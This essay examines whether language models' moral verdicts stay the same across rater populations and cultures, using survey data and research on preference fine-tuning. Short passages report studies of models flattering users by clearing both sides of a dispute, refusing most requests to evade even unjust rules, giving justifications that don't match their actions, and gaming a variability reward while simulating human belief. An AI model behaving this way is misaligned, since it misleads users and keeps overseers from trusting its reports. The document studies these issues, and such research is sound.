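# Do AI moral verdicts stay the same across rater populations and cultures, and would that show they track moral truth?

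## What is the test, and what is it meant to find out?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral questions. A moral verdict is a judgment, by a person or a model, that a stated act is right, wrong, permissible or better than another. Models learn to produce these verdicts from what people have written and from the ratings people give to a model's answers. A model that gives sensible verdicts may therefore have learned something about what is right, or only what those people would say. A single good answer can't distinguish between these possibilities. One proposed test is to change which people the model learns from and see whether its verdicts change too.

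Suppose a company makes two copies of one model, trains one further on ratings from Americans and the other on ratings from Swedes, and then asks both whether divorce is justifiable. King's College London's *UK now among most socially liberal of countries* (2023) reports that 79 percent of Swedes and 38 percent of Americans call divorce justifiable, based on the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey of values in many countries. If the Swedish copy approves of divorce and the American copy doesn't, the copies have most likely picked up their raters' opinions. If both give the same verdict, something other than the difference between the raters determined it, and the hope behind the test is that this might be moral truth.

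A model's rater pool is the people whose judgments train or score it. A verdict is invariant if it stays the same when the rater pool, training text, developer or language changes. Invariance is only interesting where the pools differ, since two copies that both condemn torture for fun are repeating what every pool already thinks. The most useful questions are therefore disagreement cases, where the majorities in different pools give opposite verdicts. Divorce may not be one. Only 38 percent of Americans call it justifiable, but that doesn't mean most condemn it, because the survey analysis allows for a middle group who find an act potentially justifiable. The death penalty doesn't clearly qualify either, since 30 percent of Americans and 8 percent of Swedes call it justifiable, and the two majorities may not be opposed.

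The models may reproduce only part of the difference between their rater pools. The two publics differ by 41 points on divorce. Suppose researchers put the question to each copy many times, and the Swedish copy calls divorce justifiable in 65 percent of its answers and the American copy in 55 percent. The 10-point gap between the copies is about a quarter of the gap between the publics. The share of the difference between two pools that reappears between their models is called the pass-through. It would be one under plain copying and zero under full invariance.

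Low pass-through can also have ordinary explanations. The two copies began as the same model, so they can agree about divorce because of what that model learned before any rater saw it. Different models can also agree because of a shared source, meaning training text, synthetic data or company policy that they have in common. Where the rater pools themselves agree, the explanation may be shared bias. A moral error common to all the pools would pass into every copy and look like consensus.

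### Where people's judgments enter a model

Training has two relevant stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large body of text, piece by piece. Nobody tells it what is right at this stage, but the text is full of people praising, blaming and excusing one another, so the model has to predict their moral opinions to predict the text well.

Preference fine-tuning comes later and moves the model toward the answers a rater pool prefers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers and the developer fits a second model, the reward model, to their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score r, usually chosen so that

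P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Suppose 80 percent of the Swedish raters and 40 percent of the American raters prefer an answer that defends divorce to one that condemns it. The answer defending divorce would then score about 1.4 higher than the other in the Swedish pool and about 0.4 lower in the American one. Training would push the Swedish copy of the model toward defending divorce and the American copy toward condemning it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It replaces each score with the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's current probability under the model to its probability before fine-tuning, and it adjusts the model until these values fit the raters' choices.

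Neither method has a term for whether the raters are correct. The model could still learn something beyond their opinions. The formula fits the comparisons that raters made, but a deployed model gets many questions that no rater saw, and its answers to those depend on how it generalizes.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, ran a real version of the procedure. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five model answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities. They then used DPO to fine-tune separate copies of seven models on the ratings of different groups: women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. They did not compare Americans with Germans, and a toxicity rating is not quite a moral verdict, but the procedure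 is otherwise the same as in the imagined case.

In their data, raters gave different scores to the same answer about 85 percent of the time, so a pool often has no single opinion and the developer has to decide how to combine the ratings. Fine-tuning on every individual rating lowered measured toxicity by 0.242. Using the majority's rating lowered it by 0.158, and keeping only the answers on which all raters agreed lowered it by 0.039. The last rule discards most of the data, which may partly explain its smaller effect. A fair comparison between an American and a Swedish copy would have to combine ratings the same way for both, because otherwise a difference between the copies might come from the developer's method.

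### Tracking and mirroring

A model is tracking if its verdicts depend on what is morally correct, so they would stay correct even if its raters were wrong. It is mirroring if it gives the verdicts that its raters, or the people who wrote its training text, would give. When the raters are right, both kinds of model give the same verdicts.

British opinion on homosexuality shows how a model that mirrors its raters could give different verdicts from one that tracks moral truth. According to King's College London, 12 percent of the British public called homosexuality justifiable in 1981, and 66 percent did in 2022. A mirroring model would probably condemn it if the raters came from 1981, and probably not if they came from 2022. A tracking model would give the same verdict with either pool, so it would disagree with the prevailing opinion in one of those years.

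Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) drew the same contrast for plain facts in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center. A model trained to answer questions about a diamond in a vault might report where the diamond is, or it might simulate what a human watching the camera would believe. Any mistake in the human-labeled training data favors the simulation.

Someone can in principle open a vault to check whether a diamond is inside, but there is no comparable way to check a moral verdict. Disagreement cases are useful because they don't require such a check. If an act is either justifiable or not, and the majorities in two rater populations contradict each other about it, one majority is wrong, and we don't need to know which. Two copies of the model that both mirror their raters will also contradict each other, so one of them will be wrong, while two copies that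 both track the truth will agree.

### What "moral truth" means here

That argument works only if there is a single right answer, and philosophers differ over what would make an answer right. A moral realist holds that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, every rater pool could be mistaken at once, as everyone once was about the age of the planet, and a model that tracks moral truth might contradict all of them.

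Others take moral truth to be what people would endorse on reflection, if they knew the relevant facts and had resolved the contradictions in their own views. Majorities can still err, because survey respondents usually haven't reflected in this way. But on this view the raters' answers are more closely connected to moral truth, and a model could track that truth by working out what the raters' own commitments imply.

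The choice between these views changes what the test can show. For a realist, if the two copies contradict each other about the same act in the same circumstances, at least one has failed to track moral truth. Someone who starts from reflective endorsement has to allow that Americans and Swedes might still disagree however long they reflected, in which case both copies could be right about their own people. Relativism allows this from the outset, because it holds that moral truth varies with culture. So a difference between the copies is stronger evidence against tracking for a realist than for anyone else.

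### Four things a study can change

Researchers have made many comparisons that resemble the imagined case, varying the raters, the pretraining text, the developer's country, or the language or nationality in the prompt. Only changing the raters or the pretraining text necessarily changes what the model learned from.

Changing the raters is easier than changing the pretraining text, because a developer can fine-tune many copies of one pretrained model. Changing the pretraining text means training a new model from scratch. One way to change the text is to build a vintage language model, which is pretrained only on text published before a set year. This replaces today's authors with earlier ones.

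Varying the developer's country is a less controlled test. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten models from Chinese companies with ten from American companies, and found that all of them answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Chinese and American companies may use different text, raters and rules, or they may use much the same text. Outsiders seldom know which, because companies publish little about their training data. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of text, raters and rules.

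Researchers can change the prompt without changing the model. Haslett and colleagues also asked their questions in both English and Chinese, and told each model that it was Chinese, that it was American, or nothing about nationality. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared models' answers with population-level opinion data because they suspected that a model could be skilled in a language without reflecting its speakers' values. Stating a nationality can have a very large effect. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer survey questions as an average human being, and its answers were 4.10 units from those of Jordanians on a standard map of cultural values. When the prompt described a person born and living in Jordan, the distance fell to 0.36. Since only the prompt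 had changed, the model must already have been able to imitate Jordanian opinion fairly well.

Variation of this last kind is little evidence either way about whether a model tracks moral truth. A historian can describe how a medieval bishop would judge usury without sharing the judgment, and a model that answers as a Jordanian on request may be doing something similar. Mixing up the four also makes results hard to interpret. Tao and colleagues found that five OpenAI models released between 2020 and 2024 all leaned toward self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity and support for gender equality. They offered three possible causes: prompts in English, skewed training text, and the values of a development team based in the United States. They had not varied these separately, so they could not determine which were responsible.

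### Which populations, and how to measure them

The weakness of a test on Americans and Swedes is that the two groups can disagree about divorce and still share assumptions that most of the world doesn't hold. Both groups are WEIRD, a label that Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) coined in *The Weirdest People in the World?* for people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The two countries that Ali and colleagues recruited from are WEIRD too. Henrich and colleagues cite an analysis of leading psychology journals, which found that 96 percent of research subjects came from countries with 12 percent of the world's population. Their own review found that these subjects are often outliers compared with the rest of humanity, including in moral reasoning.

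To cover a wider range of people, researchers mostly use the World Values Survey, which has run in waves since 1981. By its own account (World Values Survey, 2025), it has collected data from over 120 countries, and its eighth wave began in January 2024. Researchers studying moral verdicts can use its block of 19 items, each of which names an action, such as divorce, euthanasia or terrorism. Respondents rate each action from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and a model can answer in the same format.

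The map on which GPT-4o was so far from Jordan is the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is based on ten questions from the same surveys. One question is whether greater respect for authority in the near future would be good, bad, or something the respondent doesn't mind. A statistical procedure reduces the answers to two scores, which determine each country's position. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), one dimension runs from traditional to secular values and reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society, and the other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how freely individuals plan their own lives.

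The map is convenient but imprecise for this test. In Tao and colleagues' reconstruction, its two dimensions capture 39 percent of the variation in people's answers. Only two of the ten questions, on homosexuality and abortion, ask whether an act is justifiable. Others ask how happy people are, whether they trust others and whether they have signed a petition. A model placed next to Finland, as GPT-4o was, resembles Finns in general outlook, but its verdict on a particular act could still differ from theirs. The survey's organizers also describe the worldwide drift toward secular and self-expression values as an "emancipatory moral progression". They may be right, but anyone using the map to look for moral truth can't assume that at the start.

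The Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 (MFQ-2) measures moral priorities using 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. One loyalty statement reads, "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country." Two people can give that statement the same rating and still disagree about whether a particular deserter did wrong, so matching MFQ-2 scores do not establish that people reach the same moral verdicts.

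The MFQ-2 also separates some populations poorly. Haslett and colleagues compared individual respondents with national averages, using MFQ-2 answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. The Chinese average was slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese participants' answers. On the WVS items, the Chinese average was closer to individual Chinese respondents. Because the test depends on finding questions where two publics differ, the WVS items look like the better place to start, at least for China and the United States.

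## What would a model that tracks moral truth do differently from one that mirrors its raters?

The World Values Survey covers acts that people in one country call justifiable and people in another condemn. To build a test from them, a researcher has to predict how a model that mirrors its raters and a model that tracks moral truth would each answer, and then find the questions where the predictions differ.

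When the majorities in both rater populations condemn an act, two models that mirror their raters will probably agree, and so will two models that track moral truth, so the researcher can't use agreement to tell the two kinds apart. The predictions differ only when the majorities disagree. The models that mirror their raters should then contradict each other, while those that track moral truth should still agree. Similarly, in the vault example from Christiano and colleagues, the two kinds of model give identical answers until somebody tampers with the camera.

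If the majorities in both rater pools were wrong about a case, two copies of a model that tracks moral truth would also both disagree with those majorities. But a researcher could count this as evidence of tracking only if they already knew the majorities were wrong.

### Counting agreements

Real models are not perfectly consistent, so the prediction has to allow for slips. Suppose each mirror gives its own pool's majority verdict 90 percent of the time and the opposite verdict otherwise, and one copy's slips are independent of the other's. Where the pools agree, the copies agree if neither slips or if both do:

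0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82.

In a disagreement case, they agree only if exactly one of them slips:

2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

Now suppose that both copies are trackers and each is right 90 percent of the time. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which again happens in 82 percent of cases, whatever the raters' opinions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) gives the expected agreement rate for two independent models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ as p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

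The likelihood ratio, which forensic experts use to express how strongly a DNA match counts against a suspect, also works here. *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (Fenton and Neil, 2021) defines it as the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If mirroring is the only alternative to tracking, one agreement on a disagreement case favors tracking by 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6 to 1, and one contradiction favors mirroring by the same factor. When the copies agree on eight cases out of ten, the two contradictions cancel two of the agreements, and multiplying the six remaining factors of 4.6 gives odds of about 9,000 to 1 in favor of tracking. Someone who began by thinking mirroring 100 times more likely than tracking should end up thinking tracking about 90 times more likely.

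That figure depends heavily on the slip rate. If the copies follow their raters, or the truth, only 70 percent of the time, two mirrors agree on 42 percent of disagreement cases and two trackers on 58 percent. Eight agreements in ten then favor tracking by only about 7 to 1. Researchers can reduce slips by asking each question repeatedly. Sauter and Schirmer (2026, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*) put each dilemma to each model 60 times, with ten repetitions for each combination of three question formats and two option orders, and averaged the answers. Researchers can also use cases where the pools agree to estimate roughly how reliably a copy gives its raters' verdict.

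The calculation also treats the ten cases as independent evidence. If all ten concern sex outside marriage, one general attitude in the models could decide every answer, and ten agreements might be little more evidence than one.

A high agreement rate doesn't mean high accuracy. Jo and colleagues point out that two models will agree more often than the formula predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. In the extreme case, if two truth-tracking models get the same nine out of ten questions right and give the same wrong answer to the tenth, they agree every time, although each is 90 percent accurate.

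The result may also fit neither hypothesis. Five agreements in ten would not change the odds between tracking and mirroring, but a model of either kind would have less than a 2 percent chance of producing exactly five. It would be better to conclude that the copies mirror their raters on some questions and not on others.

### A shared source makes the same prediction

A third hypothesis is that both copies ignore their raters and follow a shared source, perhaps the pretraining text that the original model learned from before the copies were made. If each copy follows that source 90 percent of the time, they will agree on 82 percent of all cases, whatever the two pools of raters think.

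| What the two copies follow | Agreement where the pools agree | Agreement where the pools disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Each its own raters' majority | 82% | 18% |
| Moral truth | 82% | 82% |
| A shared source | 82% | 82% |

The likelihood ratio between tracking moral truth and a shared source is 0.82/0.82, or 1, so eight agreements in ten don't favor either explanation, and 800 in 1,000 wouldn't either.

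Suppose a researcher starts by giving tracking a probability of 1 percent, mirroring 49 percent and a shared source 50 percent, and the copies then agree on eight disagreement cases out of ten. Mirroring drops to about 0.01 percent, tracking rises to about 2 percent, and the shared source rises to about 98 percent. The shared source gains nearly all of the probability that mirroring loses because it started out 50 times likelier than tracking. In Fenton and Neil's terms, "the hypothesis is false" now covers two possibilities, and one of them, the shared source, predicts the result as well as tracking does. With these starting probabilities, the likelihood ratio in favor of tracking is about 2 to 1 instead of 9,000 to 1.

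The 50 percent figure is only an illustration, and studies of how much real models have in common can inform a better estimate. The figure should presumably be high for two copies of the same pretrained model. Adding more raters or more questions of the same kind won't separate the effect of tracking moral truth from that of a shared source. A researcher has to change the source as well.

The test is much better at showing that a pair of models doesn't track moral truth than at showing that it does. If the copies agree on only two out of ten disagreement cases, the odds favor mirroring over tracking by about 9,000 to 1, and mirroring over a shared source by the same amount.

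### Pass-through

Counting agreements treats each verdict as a yes or a no, and so throws away information about how far apart the pools and the models are. Pass-through keeps it. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the two rater pools that call an act justifiable, and let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of answers in which the corresponding copies do. Then

pass-through = (m₁ − m₂) / (p₁ − p₂).

In the imagined divorce case, this ratio was 10/41, or about a quarter. Values near 1 indicate copying, values near 0 indicate invariance, and values in between suggest that the raters moved the copies part of the way from a common starting point.

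A simple model of training makes this precise. Suppose each copy's answers are a weighted average of a starting point s, which both copies share, and the opinion p of its own raters:

m = (1 − w)s + wp.

Subtracting one copy's equation from the other's cancels s and leaves m₁ − m₂ = w(p₁ − p₂), so the pass-through is w, the weight on the raters' opinions.

The shared starting point cancels out of the pass-through, so low pass-through gives no information about whether that starting point was right. Suppose that 70 percent of one pool and 30 percent of the other approve of an act, and that w is 0.25. If the starting point is 90 percent approval, the copies end up at 85 and 75 percent. If it is 10 percent, they end up at 25 and 15 percent. The pass-through is 0.25 in both cases, but the first pair of copies mostly approves of the act and the second mostly condemns it.

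Pass-through can also exceed 1. Suppose 60 percent of one pool and 40 percent of the other approve. Mirrors that give their own pool's majority verdict 90 percent of the time will approve in 90 percent and 10 percent of their answers, respectively. The mirrors then differ by 80 points where the pools differ by 20, which is a pass-through of 4. Models do exaggerate human tendencies in other areas. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* reports that GPT-4o and other models showed a larger bias than human participants when judging competence from faces.

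The ratio becomes unreliable when the pools barely differ. With 100 answers from each copy and opinion near an even split, chance typically shifts the gap between the copies by about 7 points. That changes the pass-through by nearly 0.2 if the pools are 40 points apart, and by 0.7 if they are 10 points apart. A safer method is to use many questions, plot the gap between the copies against the gap between the pools, and take the slope of the line as the pass-through.

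### Why invariance is cheap

A model that condemned every act it was asked about would have a pass-through of zero and would agree with its twin on all ten disagreement cases. By the arithmetic above, that favors tracking over mirroring by nearly 4 million to 1, a better score than two models that did track moral truth would usually get. Two copies that refuse every question would score equally well if the researcher counts a refusal as an answer.

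Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) make this objection to their own method in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They write that invariance is "necessary but not sufficient" for moral sensitivity, because a model that produced the same generic text every time would get a perfect score.

The problem also arises with models whose verdicts vary. Suppose two models each condemn nine acts in ten, choosing which ones at random. They agree whenever both condemn or both approve, so their agreement rate is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 percent. Two models that track moral truth and are each right 90 percent of the time would agree at the same rate.

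Kilov and colleagues asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 short cases, then added distracting material to the cases and asked again. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, each model's old and new lists scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average. To find out whether that was high, they also compared each model's lists for 500 pairs of unrelated cases, which scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The new lists therefore stayed closer to the originals than chance resemblance would explain.

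A researcher can do the same with verdicts by comparing one copy's verdict on a case with the other copy's verdict on a different, randomly chosen case. If two trackers each condemn about half of the acts, their agreement should fall from 82 percent to about 50 percent when the cases no longer match. Agreement between the two models that condemn nine acts in ten at random will stay at 82 percent, because their verdicts don't depend on the case.

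Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, so rephrasing a question could change the decision even when the physical action stayed the same. Cheung told 404 Media that people don't show this bias, and the researchers suggest that companies may introduce it when they fine-tune their models. Two copies of a model with this bias would agree on many yes-or-no questions whoever their raters were. Asking each question in both directions would expose the bias, because "no, you shouldn't tell her" and "no, you shouldn't keep it from her" contradict each other.

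A model can also give a fixed answer that favors the user. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave each conflict to four models twice, once as the original poster told it and once from the side of the other person, whom the forum had blamed. DeepSeek's model cleared both parties in 82.3 percent of the conflicts through its developer interface, but in 43.0 percent through its consumer interface. A model that clears every user will look very stable across rater pools while giving contradictory verdicts about who was to blame. Because results can differ this much between interfaces, researchers comparing two models should access both in the same way.

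Refusals are harder to interpret. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked 18 model configurations to help users get around rules. Some of the rules were just, and others were unjust, illegitimate, unfairly applied or open to a justified exception. The models helped with 4.2 percent of requests to evade the just rules and 24.6 percent of requests to evade the others, so they made some distinction but refused most requests of both kinds. Grok-4 helped with 58.0 percent of requests to evade the other rules, but also with 33.5 percent of requests to evade just ones, and Pattison and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive rather than better at telling the rules apart.

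However, a model can refuse to help someone break a rule without judging that breaking it would be wrong. In more than half of their refusals concerning the defective rules, the models discussed whether the rule deserved obedience. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) also suggests that models can often identify what matters in a case. It found that leading models' marking guides for moral analyses include 83 to 89 percent of the considerations in human-written ones. A researcher who wants a verdict should therefore ask for one directly and not infer it from whether the model helps.

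### Verdicts must change when the case does

Software testers have long had a way to deal with programs that always give the same answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), which sets out a method for testing language software, pairs two kinds of test. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the output. For example, swapping one place name for another shouldn't change whether a program classes a review as positive. A directional expectation test makes a change that should shift the output in a particular direction.

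The moral version of a directional test needs two cases that differ in a morally relevant feature. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) uses pairs such as lying to save innocent lives and lying to save your public face. Both copies should judge the second lie more harshly, whichever pool rated them. A model that condemns all lying equally fails this test, even if its verdicts stay the same across rater pools.

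Sauter and Schirmer measured this kind of change in 22 models. They calculated how much more likely a model was to choose to break a moral rule in an altered case than in the original, so a model with a fixed answer would score zero. Pass-through instead compares two rater pools on the same case. The alterations spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the person deciding. Most of the shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points toward breaking the rule.

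The model's verdicts have to change with the relevant features and in the right direction, because a model could score high for variety by answering at random. *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's follow-up to its report on the vault, describes this failure in a proposal to reward models for giving more variable answers. A model could earn the reward by using its internal state as a source of random numbers while still simulating what a human would believe.

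Choosing the right direction takes moral judgment, which the test was supposed to avoid. A greater willingness to break rules for one's family may seem like a bias to someone who thinks everyone's interests count equally, but correct to someone who believes in special duties to relatives. The safest features to test are those that both rater pools recognize as relevant, such as whether a lie saves lives. But the raters' own judgments also change with those features, so a model that mirrors its raters well would pass too.

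A model can match people's verdicts more often than another model does, yet match the shifts in those verdicts less closely when a scenario changes. Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. People's verdicts moved most when the case involved someone close to them, by 12.2 points on average, and least when the benefits were spelled out, by 8.3 points. Most of the models responded most strongly to the benefits. GPT-4o Mini matched the human preference in 65 percent of the original scenarios, compared with 35 percent for OpenHermes-2.5, a small open model. But when the researchers added vivid suffering, OpenHermes's shifts across scenarios had a correlation of 0.61 with the human shifts, compared with 0.50 for GPT-4o Mini. A researcher testing whether a model mirrors its raters should therefore check both its verdicts and its shifts.

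A model's explanations can't replace these checks. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 models and found that they used the same lofty moral language in nearly every dilemma, and that some models gave justifications that didn't match the actions they chose. Researchers who study moral competence call the wider difficulty the "facsimile problem". As *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes it, nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process that produces a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer appears to express.

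Directional tests rule out models with fixed or random answers, but they don't rule out the third hypothesis, that the models agree because they learned from a shared source. That source can supply the distinctions between cases as well as the verdicts. Two copies trained on the same novels, sermons and advice columns before any rater feedback could both have learned from those texts that lying to save a life is better than lying to avoid embarrassment.

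## Where do human populations disagree morally, and when is the disagreement only apparent?

The test needs cases where populations disagree morally, and these are harder to find than one might expect. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) reports a search for counterexamples to seven proposed moral universals. It quotes the philosophers John Locke, who wrote in 1690 that hardly any moral principle had escaped the contempt of some society, and Jesse Prinz, who concluded in 2007 that examples of moral universals are hard to find.

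"Is It Good to Cooperate?" drew on ethnographies, the accounts anthropologists write after living among a people, from 60 societies chosen to represent the world's regions and limit the influence of common ancestry. The researchers searched for moral judgments about helping family, helping one's group, repaying favors and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. In 961 of the 962 observations they found, people regarded the behavior as good. The exception was from the Chuuk of the Pacific, where one ethnographer found that people admired open stealing because it showed dominance. In seven other passages about the Chuuk, respecting property was considered good.

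The coding was generous, since the mere mention of "property rights" counted as approval. The evidence was also uneven, as Curry and colleagues found approval of respecting property in 54 societies but approval of dividing disputed resources in only nine. They recorded only whether people approved of a behavior, not how strongly or what happened when two of the seven behaviors conflicted. They had the impression that family came before group in some societies and after it in others. They also noticed that societies differed over who could own what, including whether people could own each other, so two societies can both endorse property and give opposite verdicts on slavery.

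So people can agree almost universally on general rules and still disagree about many cases. The rules also don't cover every moral subject. In a comment published with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that every culture has moral views about sex, which a theory of morality as cooperation explains poorly.

### Same direction, different strength

Studies that put identical cases to people in many countries mostly find that populations lean the same way but differ in how strongly. The largest is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analyzed 39.6 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). They varied nine features of the accidents and calculated how much each changed a character's chance of being spared. Being young rather than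 old raised that chance by 49 percentage points.

They then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents into three clusters by the similarity of their preferences. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one includes Japan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern one consists of Latin America and places with French influence. The clusters differ mainly in strength of preference. For example, Eastern countries favor the young less than the others do, and Southern countries have a weaker preference for humans over pets. Among the 492,921 people who described themselves in a survey, no division by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences.

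Most Moral Machine dilemmas are therefore poorly suited to the invariance test, because a model that mirrored Japanese raters and one that mirrored Colombian raters would probably both spare the child. Pass-through could still show whether the models had learned the difference in how strongly the two groups prefer this.

The same website collected answers to three versions of the trolley problem, in which one death can prevent five. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the choices of 70,000 people. On average across countries, 81 percent would divert a runaway trolley onto a track where it kills one worker instead of five. If the one worker's body stops the trolley, 72 percent would divert it. Only 51 percent would push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. In every country, support for sacrificing one person was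 highest in the first case and lowest in the third, but the percentages varied by country.

Average acceptance of 51 percent and large differences between countries suggest that majorities in some pairs of countries disagree about the footbridge case. Americans accepted the sacrifice much more often than Chinese or Japanese respondents did. However, the respondents were volunteers, and about a third were young, college-educated men, so the majority view in a country's sample may not be the majority view in that country. An online sample also leaves out people with some ways of life. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save several among horticulturalists in Nicaragua.

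Two populations can also agree that an act is wrong and differ over what excuses it. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told short stories to 322 people in ten societies, eight of them small groups of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners. In the stories, a man hit someone, stole a bag, poisoned a well or broke a food taboo. In some versions he meant to do it or had a motive, and in others it was an accident or he had a reason not to do it. Overall, the odds of a one-step harsher rating were five times as high when he had intent or a motive.

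The effect was largest in Los Angeles and in Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. Among the Himba of Namibia and the people of Yasawa, in Fiji, it was too small to distinguish from chance. Yet nearly every society excused hitting someone in self-defense, or to reach water to put out a fire. People in Los Angeles also treated insanity and honest mistakes as strong excuses, but people on Yasawa didn't accept either as an excuse.

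### Questions on which majorities are opposed

The clearest cases of moral disagreement come from the World Values Survey. In *Worldwide divergence of values*, Jackson and Medvedev (2024) compared answers to 40 of its items from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. They converted every item to a scale from 0 to 1. On divorce, where 0 means never justifiable and 1 means always justifiable, Australians averaged 0.74 and Pakistanis 0.15 in each country's most recent survey.

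These two averages are extreme enough to show which side the majority took in each country. On the survey's original ten-point scale, at least 53 percent of Australians must have answered 6 or higher, and at least 73 percent of Pakistanis 5 or lower. Divorce is therefore a disagreement case for Australians and Pakistanis, though it may not be one for Swedes and Americans.

The disagreement over divorce is fairly recent. When the survey first reached each country, Australians averaged 0.45 and Pakistanis 0.10, so both leaned against divorce. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries tended to grow further apart on 27 of the 40 items, as measured by the standard deviation of the national averages. That measure rose by 141 percent for homosexuality, 94 percent for prostitution and 61 percent for euthanasia. The other four of the seven items that diverged most were abortion, suicide, divorce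 and the importance of obedience in children. Most of the increase came in the earlier waves of the survey, after which the differences leveled off.

Countries' moral views can grow further apart even when they change in the same direction. Between 2000 and about 2020, average acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them widened by half. In general, Western and Latin American countries grew more permissive, while averages in Asia and Africa stayed about the same. Neighboring countries became more alike.

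A researcher looking for cases of disagreement should therefore pair countries from different regions and start with questions about sex, family and death. But these questions may not provide much independent evidence, because the items that diverged most all relate closely to one broad attitude about individual freedom versus obedience to the group.

### Disagreement inside a country

Even a wide gap between two countries can leave most of the disagreement inside them. In a group with equal numbers of Swedes and Americans, 58.5 percent would call divorce justifiable, going by the figures of 79 and 38 percent from King's College London. The total variance of the answers, counting each as 1 or 0, is

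0.585 × 0.415 = 0.243,

and the part that comes from the difference between the countries is

((0.79 − 0.38) / 2)² = 0.042.

Differences between Swedes and Americans account for 17 percent of the total variation, and differences within each country account for the other 83 percent. A randomly chosen Swede and American would give different answers 57 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for two randomly chosen Americans.

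Whether moral judgments vary more between societies or between individuals in the same society depends on the question. Barrett and colleagues had the same 322 people judge stories about intent and stories about excuses. For the intent stories, the estimated variance in how harshly people judged was 1.05 between societies and 0.81 between individuals in the same society. For the excuse stories, the figures were 0.37 and 1.60.

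Disagreement within a country makes the majority view in a rater pool harder to predict. If 38 percent of Americans call divorce justifiable, a random pool of 25 Americans has about a one-in-ten chance of containing a majority who do. Real rater pools are rarely random samples, which makes the risk greater. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries whose citizens agree with one another, such as Sweden, Norway, China and Ghana, tend to have moral views further from the rest of the world's. Such countries are safer choices because pools from two of them are more likely to have clear and opposing majorities.

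### When people differ about something else

People who give opposite moral verdicts may share a principle and disagree about the facts. Astuti and Bloch (2015) report in *The causal cognition of wrong doing* that people in Madagascar expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related, and hold the whole community responsible for repairing the damage. Astuti and Bloch found that these people understand the role of intention well, in incest as in other kinds of wrongdoing, but treat blame as a separate issue from the catastrophe. Their response to incest therefore doesn't show that intentions don't matter to them. An outsider who came to believe that an unknowingly incestuous marriage would bring disaster on a village might demand the same repairs.

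Apparent moral disagreement can also come from differences in circumstances. In the Moral Machine experiment, people from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed the road illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest that these people are used to seeing others break rules without much punishment. Where traffic lights often fail and people ignore them, crossing on red may be the only way to cross and may not be reckless. A respondent in Oslo and one in Lagos could give opposite verdicts on "crossing illegally" because they are imagining different traffic conditions.

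Translation can change the question. The anthropologist Dan Sperber made this objection to Barrett and colleagues in a blog post, *How not to combine ethnography and experiments* (Sperber, 2016). He doubted that "bad person", "on purpose" and "punishment" mean nearly the same thing in ten societies, or that people understood the stories the same way. The theft story involves strangers, while nearly all Yasawans know one another. Earlier fieldwork found that Yasawans thought it more acceptable to steal from expensive tourist resorts than from fellow villagers. Clark Barrett replied that differences in interpretation might explain "some, much, or all" of the variation, and that finding out would take years more work.

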